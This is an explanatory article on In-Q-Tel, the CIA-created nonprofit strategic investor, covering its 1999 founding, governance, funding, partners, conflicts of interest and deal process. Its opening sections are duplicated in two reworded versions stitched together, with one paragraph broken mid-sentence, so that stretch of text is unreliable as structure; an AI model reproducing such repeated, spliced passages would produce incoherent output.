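# In-Q-Tel and IQT Labs: Mission, Funding and Governance

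## Why the CIA created In-Q-Tel in 1999

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up In-Q-Tel, usually known as IQT, in 1999. The American nonprofit company looks for commercial technology that US intelligence and defence agencies could use. It buys small stakes in young companies, pays some of them to adapt their products, and shows those products to the agencies that fund it. Its headquarters are now in Tysons, Virginia, just outside Washington. IQT Labs, its applied research unit of engineers and data scientists, grew out of an earlier unit called Lab41. While most of In-Q-Tel backs other people's inventions, the Labs built their own prototypes and published the code, data and papers.

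In 1998 and 1999, the CIA was having trouble getting technology that ordinary companies were already using. *Our history* describes In-Q-Tel as "independent" and as a "strategic investment firm", and both descriptions go back to decisions that a small group of CIA officials made in those years. A strategic investor buys into a company mainly to get access to its technology, with profit as a secondary aim. IQT Labs later called its approach "open source", which means that anyone can read and reuse the software.

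### The problem in 1998

For much of the Cold War, the CIA was ahead of private industry in the technology it cared about most. It sponsored the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the Corona satellites. Rick Yannuzzi, who was on the CIA team that set up In-Q-Tel, wrote the fullest insider account, *In-Q-Tel* (2000). He writes that the web had given the commercial market the lead in information technology, and that money and talent had followed. A programmer at a start-up received shares, which could be worth a fortune if the company went public. The CIA could not offer anything similar, and early in 1998 its leaders concluded that it could not compete for such people.

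Ruth David, who came from Sandia National Laboratories in 1995 to run the CIA's science and technology directorate, recalled in Government Executive's *Raising The Ante* (2002) that she "had to ask for Internet access" at her desk. The government had also lost many of its technical people to staff cuts. Michael Crow, a university administrator who joined In-Q-Tel's first board, worried that the country's enemies were buying technology on the open market while the agency was not.

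An outside review reached much the same diagnosis. Soon after In-Q-Tel's launch, Congress required an independent assessment of it, and the CIA asked Business Executives for National Security, an association of business leaders, to carry it out. *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), written by a panel of 30 executives, described an "IT gap" between the agency and private firms and found that CIA systems had difficulty handling the volume of incoming information.

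The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard rulebook for US government purchasing, is much of the reason the CIA did not simply buy what start-ups were selling. The FAR sets out how agencies run competitions and what terms their contracts must include, and many of those terms "flow down" from the main contractor to its suppliers. Large defence firms have staff to handle these requirements, which a company of twenty lacks. Yannuzzi noted that small firms often turned the Defense Department away because of the cost of compliance. Smith (2014), a partner at Arnold & Porter, the law firm that advised the CIA on the founding, said small start-ups were "not interested in government contracts". Some of the companies that In-Q-Tel later backed told the 2001 panel the same about themselves. They had taken In-Q-Tel's money by then and had some reason to speak well of it, but the complaint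 was common enough that I see little reason to doubt it.

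## Why the CIA created In-Q-Tel in 1999

In-Q-Tel is an American nonprofit company that looks for commercial technology that US intelligence and defence agencies could use. It buys small stakes in young companies, pays some of them to adapt their products, and introduces those products to the agencies that fund it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set it up in 1999. It is now based in Tysons, Virginia, just outside Washington, and is usually called IQT. Its applied research unit, IQT Labs, is a group of engineers and data scientists that grew out of an earlier unit, Lab41. While most of In-Q-Tel backs other people's inventions, the Labs built their own prototypes and published code, data and papers.

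In *Our history*, In-Q-Tel calls itself "independent" and a "strategic investment firm". A strategic investor buys into a company mainly to get at its technology, and profit is secondary. Both descriptions stem from decisions that a small group of CIA officials made in 1998 and 1999, when the agency was falling behind ordinary companies in its use of computers. IQT Labs later called its approach "open source", which means that anyone can read and reuse the software.

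### The problem in 1998

For much of the Cold War, the CIA was ahead of private industry in the technology it cared about most, sponsoring the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the Corona satellites. Rick Yannuzzi, a member of the CIA team that set up In-Q-Tel, writes in *In-Q-Tel* (2000) that by the 1990s the commercial market led in information technology, especially once the web arrived, and that money and talent had followed. Programmers at start-ups received shares that could be worth a fortune if their company later went public. The CIA could offer nothing comparable, and early in 1998 its leaders concluded that it could not compete for such people.

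Ruth David, who came from Sandia National Laboratories in 1995 to run the CIA's science and technology directorate, found the situation dire. She recalled in Government Executive's *Raising The Ante* (2002) that she "had to ask for Internet access" at her own desk. The government had also lost many of its technical people to staff cuts. Michael Crow, a university administrator who joined In-Q-Tel's first board, worried that the country's enemies were using the same technology as the commercial market, to which the agency had no access.

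An outside review reached much the same diagnosis. Congress required an independent assessment of In-Q-Tel soon after its launch, and the CIA asked Business Executives for National Security to carry it out. The resulting report by a panel of 30 executives, *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), described an "IT gap" between the agency and private firms and found that CIA systems were struggling with the volume of incoming information.

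The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard rulebook for US government purchasing, is much of the reason the CIA did not simply buy what start-ups were selling. The FAR tells agencies how to run competitions and what terms to put in contracts, and many of those terms "flow down" from the main contractor to its suppliers. Large defence firms employ people to handle these requirements, but a company of twenty usually does not. Yannuzzi noted that small firms often refused Defense Department contracts because of what compliance would cost them. Smith (2014), a partner at Arnold & Porter, the law firm that advised the CIA on the founding, wrote that small start-ups were "not interested in government contracts". Some of the companies that In-Q-Tel later backed told the 2001 panel the same about themselves. They had taken In-Q-Tel's money by then and had some reason to speak well of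 it, but their complaint matches what the Defense Department had already learned.

Start-ups raised their money from venture capital instead. A venture capital fund pools money from investors and buys shares in young private companies. Most of those companies fail or return little, so the fund depends on the few that are bought by larger firms or sell shares to the public. The CIA wanted access to these start-ups and their investors, few of whom knew what the agency needed.

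### The founding

David worked out the original concept with her deputy, Joanne Isham, and it soon gained the support of George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence. In May 1998 Tenet launched a review called "Strategic Direction", which already called for "an external nonprofit enterprise" with electronic links to leading researchers. Yannuzzi treated the timing as good luck for David, but the wording suggests that her idea, or something close to it, had reached the director's office by May.

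That summer the CIA gave the concept to a few senior staff, who spent four months presenting it in Silicon Valley and elsewhere. With help from Arnold & Porter and the consulting firm Arthur Andersen, they interviewed more than 100 people. Many of the investors, executives and congressional staff they met disliked some part of the plan, and the team changed it considerably.

The team also looked at what the government already had. Business Executives for National Security explained why the existing models fell short:

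- Federally funded research and development centres, private nonprofits that work for a sponsoring agency, were too slow and bureaucratic.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pursued technology beyond the state of the art. The CIA mostly wanted good technology that already existed, adapted to its own use.
- Research laboratories cost a lot and took years to deliver.

So the team designed a hybrid. Smith later said it was modeled on the strategic investment groups at Intel, Motorola and Disney, which buy stakes in start-ups whose products matter to the parent company.

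At the end of 1998 the CIA gave the plan to Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, who agreed to start the company with a group of other private citizens. They incorporated it in Delaware as Peleus, Inc., under a certificate dated 16 February 1999. It has no shareholders, and it later qualified under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts charitable, scientific and educational organisations from federal income tax. Such organisations may make money, but they have no owners to pay profits to, and they must file public tax returns. In-Q-Tel's legal claim to independence is mainly that private citizens founded it and the CIA does not own it. But the agency wrote the concept, chose the founder, helped to form the board and gave the company its first contract in March 1999. A multi-year Charter Agreement followed in July.

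The board hired Gilman Louie as the first chief executive on 21 September 1999. Stanford's *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley* credits him with the popular Falcon F-16 flight simulator, and he had last worked at the games arm of the toy company Hasbro. Eight days after hiring him, the company announced its existence under the name In-Q-It. It changed its name to In-Q-Tel in January 2000. The "Q" refers to the gadget-maker in the James Bond films.

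In-Q-Tel had the power to invest from the start, but its emphasis on start-ups owes a good deal to press coverage of its launch. According to the 2001 panel, it began as a systems integrator, a firm that picks existing products and fits them together for a client. The first results were disappointing. In-Q-Tel then wrote specific requirements and invited bids, but two of the projects went to Science Applications International Corporation, a long-standing government contractor and not the kind of company In-Q-Tel was meant to reach. On launch day, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* presented the company as the CIA's venture capital firm, and more than 250 small companies responded with ideas. Route Fifty's *CIA start-up will tough it out in commercial world* (2000) put the number of inquiries above 400 by January 2000, when In-Q-Tel had a staff of 12.

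Accounts differ on whose idea In-Q-Tel was. Yannuzzi named David and Isham as the first senior officials to see that the CIA needed new partnerships with private firms. German, in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (2025), calls Sue Gordon "the driving force". Gordon was a career CIA officer who later became the second-highest intelligence official in the country, and her biography at The Cipher Brief credits her with designing In-Q-Tel and driving its formation. She told German that she had insisted on the "Q" in the name. Yannuzzi called Augustine the founder, while Stanford lists Louie as the founder, although he arrived seven months after the incorporation.

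Most of this is consistent if David had the idea and others built the company. Yannuzzi did not name the staff who took over David's concept in the summer of 1998, and Gordon may well have led them. However, her interviews with German took place 25 years later, while Yannuzzi wrote within about a year of the launch.

The plan had opponents. Crow told German that administrators wanted to "kill this thing" and that some established contractors felt threatened. Several members of the 2001 panel were also sceptical initially, asking why taxpayers should fund a nonprofit that competed with private investors and whether it could be legal. The panel decided that it was, because the CIA Act of 1949 lets the agency spend money outside the usual purchasing rules.

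Accounts differ on how far the arrangement departed from the FAR. Yannuzzi described an agreement that did not use the FAR at all and borrowed from a more flexible type of contract that Congress had allowed the Defense Department to use. Molzahn interviewed the CIA's contracting officer and wrote in *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (2003) that the contracts did follow the FAR, with the 1949 act used to waive certain clauses. The difference hardly matters to a start-up, since either arrangement lets In-Q-Tel offer it a deal without most of the usual government terms.

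### The original mission and its limits

The CIA asked In-Q-Tel to find or develop information technology that would solve the agency's hardest problems. The first work program covered four areas:

- **Information security:** detecting intruders and protecting networks and data.
- **Use of the internet:** browsing without being observed, and checking that content is authentic.
- **Distributed architectures:** making old or custom-built systems work with newer ones.
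- **Knowledge generation:** combining maps, images and other data, and recovering evidence from computers.

Within those areas the CIA and the board set several limits.

In-Q-Tel would do only unclassified work, at least at first, so that it could deal with all kinds of companies, universities and individuals. But this meant the CIA had to describe secret problems in unclassified terms. In 1999 officials gathered about 500 suggestions from across the agency, reduced them to 30 or 40, and then cut the list again, partly to keep classified information out of it. Business Executives for National Security found that some people in offices with inherently secret problems doubted they were getting value for money and saw In-Q-Tel's budget as a "tax" on their own.

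In-Q-Tel would also invest mainly where a CIA need overlapped with a commercial market, because companies had little reason to take part otherwise and private investors would pay part of the development cost. The overlap was large by 1999. Businesses also wanted software for translation, data mining and mapping, and Yannuzzi thought that commercial spending on information security already exceeded spending by the intelligence agencies. Lee Ault, the first chairman, said in the launch announcement, reproduced in SourceWatch's *In-Q-It, Inc*, that the CIA was "not the only entity looking for answers to these problems".

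A third rule barred "black boxes", innovations that the government would later classify. A company cannot build a business on a classified product, and Yannuzzi feared that even starting such work would make partners lose trust in In-Q-Tel. Customers feared that the CIA might hide a trap door in a product it had helped to fund. Openness was meant to help with both concerns, and the CIA acknowledged the relationship from launch day. German writes that some of the companies In-Q-Tel backs are still secret. The head of one company whose backing is public, which makes a tiny communicator that clips onto a back tooth, would not tell him who buys it.

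In-Q-Tel's founders planned to spend little on laboratories. They wanted a small staff that moved fast and used other people's facilities, and they saw no sense in duplicating research that private firms were already funding. The later decision to run a research unit, IQT Labs, seems at odds with this plan. But IQT Labs stayed close to the original reasoning in one respect by choosing problems that its staff could tackle quickly with "lightweight and agile methods".

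Finally, In-Q-Tel was supposed to become self-sustaining over time and rely less on CIA money. The 2001 panel thought one "big win" among its investments might be enough, and noted that the agency would then have to keep control more through its contract and less through the budget. In-Q-Tel has not become self-sustaining. German puts its assets at roughly $1 billion, and it still receives around $100 million a year from the government.

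### How the mission widened

At first In-Q-Tel accepted work only from the CIA, although other intelligence agencies could share the results. The board wanted the company to concentrate on one customer, and the 2001 panel advised it to prove itself with the CIA before taking on other customers.

In-Q-Tel received many more business plans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Molzahn counted more than 600 between September and November of that year, about as many as in the whole year before, and noted a shift towards counterterrorism technology. In 2003 In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, a mapping company that wanted to build a tool for the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. Within weeks the agency was using the tool to support US troops in Iraq. Google later bought Keyhole and turned the product into Google Earth.

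In-Q-Tel is also no longer limited to information technology. It now lists biotechnology, microchips, artificial intelligence and space systems among its fields, and the CIA's *Tech Collaboration* adds power and energy. In-Q-Tel examines about 1,000 companies each year, roughly half of which make hardware. It works with more than a dozen US government partners and with the intelligence communities of Britain and Australia, and it has offices in London, Sydney, Singapore and Munich.

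## Who pays for In-Q-Tel and who controls it

In-Q-Tel calls itself "independent", and it is in the sense that nobody else owns it. It also has a lot of freedom in choosing its investments, though the CIA seems to have more say than the founding agreements suggest. But it depends financially on the government, which supplied 86 percent of its revenue in the latest year on record.

### Ownership and the trustees

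On its website, In-Q-Tel describes itself as "not a government entity nor a part of the CIA", and its tax returns support this. The latest return, a public Form 990 reproduced in Siviq's *In Q Tel Inc*, covers April 2024 to March 2025. In it, In-Q-Tel reported that it has no members or shareholders, that no outsider can appoint its trustees, and that its board's governance decisions need no outside approval. It also acknowledged that it is bound by its charter agreement with the CIA and by the contracts the two sign each year.

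The board of trustees hires the chief executive and sets policy. In 2001 it had ten members on three-year terms, and the chief executive could attend its meetings but not vote. It now has 11 voting members, apparently including the chief executive, Steve Bowsher. Some of the others know the intelligence and defence agencies well, including George Tenet, who ran the CIA when it created the company, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Both were still trustees in the latest return. With trustees like these, the CIA's views are likely to carry weight even without a formal seat.

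### The CIA's agreements and its In-Q-Tel office

The CIA's formal control of In-Q-Tel rests on two documents, which Yannuzzi described in *In-Q-Tel*. The Charter Agreement of 1999 set the general terms for five years. The CIA modelled it on the Defense Department's more flexible research deals, known as "other transaction" agreements. A separate, renewable one-year contract provides the money and contains the work program, which describes what In-Q-Tel will do in return.

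The Charter Agreement also lets In-Q-Tel and the companies it works with keep title to their inventions, and gives the government a permanent, free licence to use them for its own purposes.

In-Q-Tel does not need the CIA's approval for individual deals. Yannuzzi wrote that the agency would judge the company by the solutions it produced, not by each decision. He compared the arrangement to a large corporation setting up a start-up because it has become too slow itself. He also warned that the CIA would have to resist its "natural inclination to micromanage".

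The CIA manages the relationship through the In-Q-Tel Interface Center (QIC), an office in its science and technology directorate that had 13 employees in 2001. The QIC collects technology problems from around the agency, passes them to In-Q-Tel and looks for officers willing to try the results. It also receives quarterly progress reports, technical reports and reports on intellectual property.

It is less clear how much power this gives the QIC. Yannuzzi wrote that In-Q-Tel designs and manages its own work program. But the contract, as quoted by Business Executives for National Security, made the QIC "responsible for overall technical, program planning and management of the work". QIC managers also advised the internal board that reviewed In-Q-Tel's projects.

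A 2016 Wall Street Journal investigation, *CIA's Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in Shadows*, found that In-Q-Tel "runs almost all investment decisions by the spy agency". People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the CIA had reviewed and approved then-chief executive Christopher Darby's outside job as chairman of a cybersecurity company.

These accounts can both be true, because In-Q-Tel could consult the CIA on its decisions without the CIA having a formal veto, and the CIA may never have had one. But In-Q-Tel has little reason to back a company that the CIA has advised against, since the CIA renews In-Q-Tel's contract every year and is the likely user of the company's product.

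### Congress and the 2001 review

Congress gave the CIA start-up money for In-Q-Tel while the company was still a concept, and it can still cut the funding. Congress also watched the company closely at first. By mid-2001, investigators from the House Appropriations Committee and the CIA's inspector general had both examined it. The review by Business Executives for National Security was the fourth in two years, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up*. C. Lawrence Meador, the technology entrepreneur who chaired the review panel, thought that was "a bit excessive".

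The panel's 30 members all came from the private sector, including venture capital, banking, technology and law. Over six months, the panel and its staff conducted more than 100 interviews. They concluded that the business model "makes sense" and that its potential advantage to the CIA outweighed the risk. By then, In-Q-Tel had looked at more than 750 business plans, signed contracts with 23 companies and started three pilots (product trials inside the agency). One was a laptop system for briefing George W. Bush as president-elect, which had previously been done with large binders of cut-and-pasted pages. A user of another pilot said it did in a few minutes what his technicians had told him would take two to three days.

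Most of the criticism was aimed at the CIA. Meador told Government Executive that new information technology had to go through six boards and 130 steps before the agency would accept it. CIA analysts were learning more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from the agency. The panel also found that the QIC put more effort into overseeing In-Q-Tel than into introducing it to possible users. In-Q-Tel was therefore judged on a process it did not control. Yannuzzi had already written that the venture would count as a failure if CIA managers did not use what it found.

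The panel was also unhappy with how In-Q-Tel's success was measured. In-Q-Tel had developed two sets of performance measures since 1999, and neither had kept up with changes in the business. Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel each defined success differently. The panel wanted In-Q-Tel to measure how quickly technology entered the CIA, whether it was actually used, and how far the company had moved towards supporting itself.

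The favourable verdict deserves some caution. The CIA chose the reviewer and, at Meador's request, checked the report for legal and security problems before its release. The panel relied on others' audits of the financial controls. One panel member, Howard Cox of the venture capital firm Greylock, later joined In-Q-Tel's board. Szoldra's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups* lists him as a trustee, and he stayed until the end of 2024. Nothing suggests that Cox had a board seat in mind in 2001, and the panel was specific about what was going wrong. The larger problem is that it had only two years of results. It recommended a full assessment in July 2004, when the first Charter Agreement would expire.

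### Where the money comes from

In-Q-Tel had a budget of about $28 million in its first year. The CIA had allocated it a total of $62.7 million by the end of March 2001, and it had received about $81 million by early June. Up to March 2001, In-Q-Tel had spent $30.1 million on programs and pilots, $10.1 million on recurring administrative costs and only $2.6 million on equity investments.

In-Q-Tel's later finances are easier to follow because of its tax returns. The table combines figures from *In Q Tel Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofits, with the latest return from Siviq. Amounts are in millions of dollars. "Contributions" are payments to support In-Q-Tel's work, and in the latest return they consist entirely of government grants.

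| Year to March | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Total assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 46.2 | 178.0 |
| 2016 | 91.4 | 112.8 | 74.5 | 472.5 |
| 2021 | 115.9 | 324.4 | 107.1 | 928.1 |
| 2022 | 98.8 | 166.2 | 116.4 | 1,033.5 |
| 2023 | 124.3 | 184.1 | 117.5 | 1,028.0 |
| 2024 | 103.3 | 108.3 | 141.6 | 997.5 |
| 2025 | 114.2 | 132.1 | 134.1 | 980.6 |

These figures fit German's estimate of around $100 million a year in public money. The Wall Street Journal put the amount at $120 million or more in 2016.

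In the year to March 2025, In-Q-Tel also earned $15.5 million in investment income. It had 206 employees, and just over half of its expenses went on pay and benefits. Its assets included $506 million in "program-related" investments, presumably mostly its stakes in start-ups, and $362 million in publicly traded securities.

In the year to March 2021, In-Q-Tel reported $202 million in "program service" revenue, which was probably profit on its investments. Earlier tax returns listed gains from selling assets on a separate line, which then dropped to zero, and program service revenue was negative in 2024, which would be strange if it came from ordinary fees. The 2021 revenue seems to be something like the "big win" that the 2001 panel thought could make In-Q-Tel self-sustaining. In-Q-Tel could have covered its expenses for the year to March 2021 almost twice over without any contributions,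 but it still received $115.9 million of them.

Over the five years to March 2025, In-Q-Tel's other income came to about $359 million, or 58 percent of its expenses. That percentage slightly overstates how much of its spending the income covered, because the shares it buys count as assets, not expenses. Its net assets of $880 million would pay for six and a half years at the current rate of spending if it could sell everything at the stated value. In-Q-Tel could therefore probably survive losing a year's contract, but it could not continue indefinitely at its present size without one.

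The rule on profits may have changed too. Under a memorandum that the 2001 panel described, half the net proceeds from investments made with CIA money went to In-Q-Tel's own projects and half to technology projects chosen by the CIA. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that In-Q-Tel could keep its profits and put them into new projects. Either the CIA and In-Q-Tel had dropped the 50/50 split by then or the newspaper simplified the rule.

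In-Q-Tel's tax returns give one total for government grants, with no breakdown by agency, so outsiders cannot tell how much still comes from the CIA. In the latest return, In-Q-Tel reported that 197 contractors had each received more than $100,000, but Form 990 requires the names of only the top five. Dugan (2021) found a $1.6 million payment to the encrypted messaging company Wickr in an earlier return and doubted that outsiders could work out what such numbers meant. In-Q-Tel would not tell German how much it had invested since its founding, but he estimated at least $1.8 billion. In-Q-Tel also reported that it does not release its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements to the public.

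### The other government partners

The CIA is no longer the only customer. Rubinson (2026), in *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*, a presentation by an In-Q-Tel vice president, listed the government partners by the year they joined:

| Year | New partners |
| --- | --- |
| 1999 | Central Intelligence Agency |
| 2001 | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (then the National Imagery and Mapping Agency) |
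| 2004 | Federal Bureau of Investigation |
| 2005 | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| 2008 | Transportation Security Administration |
| 2009 | National Reconnaissance Office; National Security Agency |
| 2010 | Department of Homeland Security, Science and Technology Directorate |
| 2018 | Customs and Border Protection; the Australian and British intelligence communities |
| 2019 | US Cyber Command |
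| 2023 | NavalX; Office of Strategic Capital; US Central Command |
| 2024 | US Space Force; Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| 2025 | Department of the Army; Department of the Navy; US Space Command; Office of Strategic Intelligence and Analysis |
| 2026 | Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration |

A timeline on In-Q-Tel's website differs slightly. It lists the Office of Naval Research instead of NavalX, a Navy innovation office, for 2023, and leaves out the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for 2024.

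Eight of the ten partners that have joined In-Q-Tel since 2023 are military commands or other parts of the Defense Department. The CIA was still In-Q-Tel's main source of money in 2016, according to the Wall Street Journal, but that was before any of these partners joined.

Rubinson compared the agencies to a venture fund's "LPs", or limited partners, the investors who provide the money and leave the decisions to the fund's managers. The comparison overstates In-Q-Tel's independence, because limited partners usually commit their money for about ten years, while the CIA's contract comes up for renewal every year.

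In October 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced an agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel (Newsroom America, *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters*, 2026). In-Q-Tel will look for companies and check their technology in the department's six priority areas: applied artificial intelligence, biomanufacturing, supplying forces under attack, quantum and battlefield information, directed-energy weapons and hypersonics. The department will find military units or offices to sponsor the products that pass, and will work out how to bring those products into use. Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary in charge, set a goal of getting commercial prototypes into field evaluations with combatant commands within 12 months.

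Dodd's goal addresses the weakness the 2001 panel found at the CIA, where good products got stuck on the way to their users. This time the customer has publicly accepted responsibility for getting products to users. The department did not announce how much it would pay. It signed with both the CIA and In-Q-Tel, which suggests that the CIA still controls other agencies' access to the company.

### Conflicts of interest and pay

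In-Q-Tel spends public money on the advice of trustees who often have their own investments in the same industry. The Wall Street Journal found in 2016 that nearly half of the trustees had a financial connection with a company In-Q-Tel had funded. At least 17 times, In-Q-Tel had backed a business with some link to a trustee, and in three cases the trustee sat on that company's board.

Charles Boyd, a retired Air Force general, joined the boards of In-Q-Tel and Forterra, a virtual reality company, in 2006. He recommended Forterra to In-Q-Tel, which invested the following year. Boyd said he took no part in the decision to invest. Forterra closed in 2010, and the only payment he reported receiving from it was $5,000. In-Q-Tel said Forterra was the only company it had funded on the recommendation of a trustee who sat on the company's board.

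Most of the links were less direct. Three trustees worked for other venture capital firms, and In-Q-Tel had invested in at least 13 businesses in which those firms already held stakes. One was the data-storage company Cleversafe, which sold for $1.3 billion in 2015. Peter Barris, an In-Q-Tel trustee, helped to run New Enterprise Associates, which had increased its stake in Cleversafe to a quarter. He neither recommended In-Q-Tel's investment nor voted on it, and he argued that In-Q-Tel had gained more from his firm than his firm had from In-Q-Tel.

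In-Q-Tel let trustees recommend companies they had ties to, as long as they disclosed the ties to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and stayed out of the review and the vote. In-Q-Tel told the newspaper that it needed people with industry connections to find good technology. A CIA spokesman said the safeguards had worked well. Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Columbia, said trustees with no commercial ties would be independent but "not much use".

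A trustee who stays out of a vote can still benefit from the investment. In-Q-Tel had found that each dollar it invested typically attracted $15 from others. That extra money makes a company more likely to succeed and its shares more valuable, including any held by a trustee's firm. The rules therefore could not prevent a trustee from gaining, although the Journal did not show that any trustee had steered money for personal gain.

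The same basic rules are still in place. In the latest return on Siviq, In-Q-Tel reported that trustees and staff must disclose conflicts and withdraw from the decision unless they get a waiver. A trustee's waiver needs approval from a majority of the board members who have no conflict. Barris was still on the board and chaired a committee. In-Q-Tel also reported a $593,748 insider transaction involving the trustee Ted Schlein. Nonprofits have to report such transactions even when nothing is wrong with them. In-Q-Tel counted nine of its 11 trustees as independent, and the other two are presumably Schlein and Bowsher.

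In 2001 In-Q-Tel required employees to take part in a long-term incentive fund, to which it contributed on their behalf. Through an employee co-investment fund, they could profit when In-Q-Tel's investments did well. Venture capital firms commonly share profits with their staff, and In-Q-Tel was competing with them for the same people. But profit sharing also gave staff at a nonprofit a reason to prefer companies that would make money over companies that would help the CIA. The latest return does not list the co-investment fund among insider transactions, so the fund may no longer exist.

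The 2001 panel found In-Q-Tel's pay high for the public sector but reasonable for the private sector, and it has remained high. By 2016 the chief executive was earning roughly $2 million a year. Bowsher's total pay in the latest return was $3.96 million, including $988,725 in base salary. Darby, who stepped down in September 2023, received about $5 million in the return for the year to March 2024, according to ProPublica. A committee of independent trustees oversees pay, using data from comparable organisations.

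Sue Gordon, who helped set up In-Q-Tel, told German that the chief executive's pay was "far less" than the head of the weapons maker Northrop Grumman earns, and complained that reporters ignore what exists because of In-Q-Tel. Northrop Grumman is an odd comparison, since it has shareholders and tens of thousands of employees. Venture capital partners would be a better one, because In-Q-Tel could lose staff to their firms. German's article gave the salary as $2 million, about half of what the latest return reports for Bowsher.

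## How In-Q-Tel invests, and how that differs from venture capital

In-Q-Tel usually invests alongside venture capital firms. Fortune's *Venture capitalism for spy games* (2013) named Kleiner Perkins and Greylock Partners among the firms that joined it in deals. Journalists often describe In-Q-Tel itself as a venture capital firm, but Smith, its outside lawyer, told the National Academies in 2014 that it was a "Strategic Investor" and "not a Venture Capital firm".

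### What a strategic investor does

The main difference is that a venture capital fund buys shares to sell them at a profit, while a strategic investor buys them to get early access to technology. The 2001 panel thought In-Q-Tel most resembled the units that large technology companies run for this second purpose. The table's description of venture funds comes from John Reinert's *In-Q-Tel* (2013), a critical legal study of the company.

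| | Typical venture capital fund | In-Q-Tel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of money | Pension funds and other institutions | Mostly government agencies, plus returns on earlier investments |
| Main goal | Selling its shares at a large profit | Getting useful technology into the agencies |
| Size of stake | Relatively large, usually with a board seat | Small, with a board observer who cannot vote |
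| Use of profits | About 20 percent to the managers, the rest to investors | Back into In-Q-Tel's own work |
| Measure of success | Financial return | Pilots and adoptions |

Return on investment "still matters" to In-Q-Tel, Rubinson noted in his 2026 slides, because the company invests alongside venture firms, which would have little reason to share deals with a partner whose investments kept failing. Gilman Louie said in 2005 that In-Q-Tel had earned a cumulative return of 26 percent.

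The pay rules are better evidence that profit comes second. In its tax return for 2010, which Reinert quotes, In-Q-Tel reported that a committee of trustees gave the whole company a yearly "performance score" for how well it had pursued its mission. The CIA had a say in the score.

### A deal from start to finish

A deal is supposed to start with an agency's problem. The QIC, the CIA's In-Q-Tel office, sends In-Q-Tel a set of problems each year. According to Mara's *Maximizing the Returns of Government Venture Capital Programs* (2011), In-Q-Tel then finds a company that might help solve one and checks the match with the QIC before investing.

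In-Q-Tel seeks out companies rather than waiting for them to apply. Soon after Steve Bowsher joined in 2006, he trained a group of associates to search magazines and blogs for promising companies and cold-call them. In-Q-Tel now invests in around 80 of the roughly 1,000 companies it looks at each year, according to Aerospace America's *Not-for-Profit Serves as Strategic Investor to Bridge Government Capability Gaps*. In the late 2000s it typically made 12 to 15 investments a year. It also writes reports on companies it does not back, so the agencies can learn about a technology even without a deal.

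In-Q-Tel's vetting of companies is unusually technical. One chief executive told an Air Force researcher in 2004 that "a bunch of PhDs" had sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions no commercial customer had asked. In-Q-Tel also checks whether a company is financially sound and whether its security is good enough to reassure the agencies.

A company that passes can get one of two deals:

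- In a technology development agreement, In-Q-Tel pays the company to adapt its product for government use. In-Q-Tel gives the typical amount as $500,000 to $3 million on its website, while Rubinson gives a maximum of $5 million.
- In an equity-only investment, In-Q-Tel just buys shares, usually for $250,000 to $500,000. It gets an early look at the technology and may pay for development later.

Both deals give In-Q-Tel a small stake and the right to send an observer to board meetings. The observer cannot vote but sees the same information as the directors. One In-Q-Tel director explained in 2004 that a company's customers are often the last to know when something is going wrong.

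Most of the money in a development deal pays for engineering. In the 2000s, only 15 to 20 percent of a typical investment was spent on shares. Mara gives the example of a company with a new antenna that the CIA needs at half the size. In-Q-Tel could pay to shrink it.

The government's free licence under the original Charter Agreement did not commit any agency to buying the finished product. Yannuzzi expected agencies to buy it through separate contracts.

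The next step is a pilot, which can go badly. Altaeros, a company In-Q-Tel backed, built an uncrewed blimp that carried a communications antenna. A government agency that was spending millions of dollars on a less capable system sent people to a demonstration, where the blimp tore apart. The agency then suggested a stronger fabric from a military supplier, and In-Q-Tel's chief of staff, Yan Zheng, told German that it worked. An ordinary investor could not easily have offered Altaeros that kind of help.

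The last step is adoption, when an agency decides to keep using the product. This is much harder to achieve than a pilot. By 2014 In-Q-Tel had invested in 225 companies, and agencies had piloted products from more than 70 percent of them. Mara found that about 25 percent of the companies backed by In-Q-Tel and OnPoint Technologies, the Army's venture fund, later won government contracts. The two percentages cover different companies and years, and Mara's may miss secret contracts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many pilots led to no purchase.

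### The claim of $40 for every dollar

In-Q-Tel has said that for each dollar it invests, venture capital firms usually invest around $40. Earlier figures were $9 in 2012, $11 in 2014 and $15 in 2016. A newsletter, Defense Tech Signals' *Editor's Brief*, gives a figure of about $18.

The ratio may have risen because private investors now put more money into defence companies. There were 290 defence-technology deals worldwide in 2025, worth nearly $9.5 billion in total and about $33 million each on average, according to Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026). It is also unclear whether the $40 includes money companies raised in later rounds.

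The ratio of private investment to In-Q-Tel's own, whatever its correct value, does not show that In-Q-Tel caused the private investment. If venture firms had already decided to put $80 million into a company before In-Q-Tel added $2 million, the ratio would be 40 to 1, even though In-Q-Tel had attracted none of that money. Halving In-Q-Tel's contribution to $1 million would make the ratio look better, at 80 to 1.

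Measuring In-Q-Tel's effect would require knowing how much the private investors would have put in without it. If they would have put in $75 million, In-Q-Tel's $2 million would have attracted another $5 million, or $2.50 for each dollar it invested.

Mara thought such claims should be taken with "a grain of salt", because private investors would almost certainly have backed the companies anyway. He surveyed 34 companies in which In-Q-Tel had bought shares, and 59 percent said they would very likely have raised enough money without it. The sample is small, and founders may overrate their own prospects.

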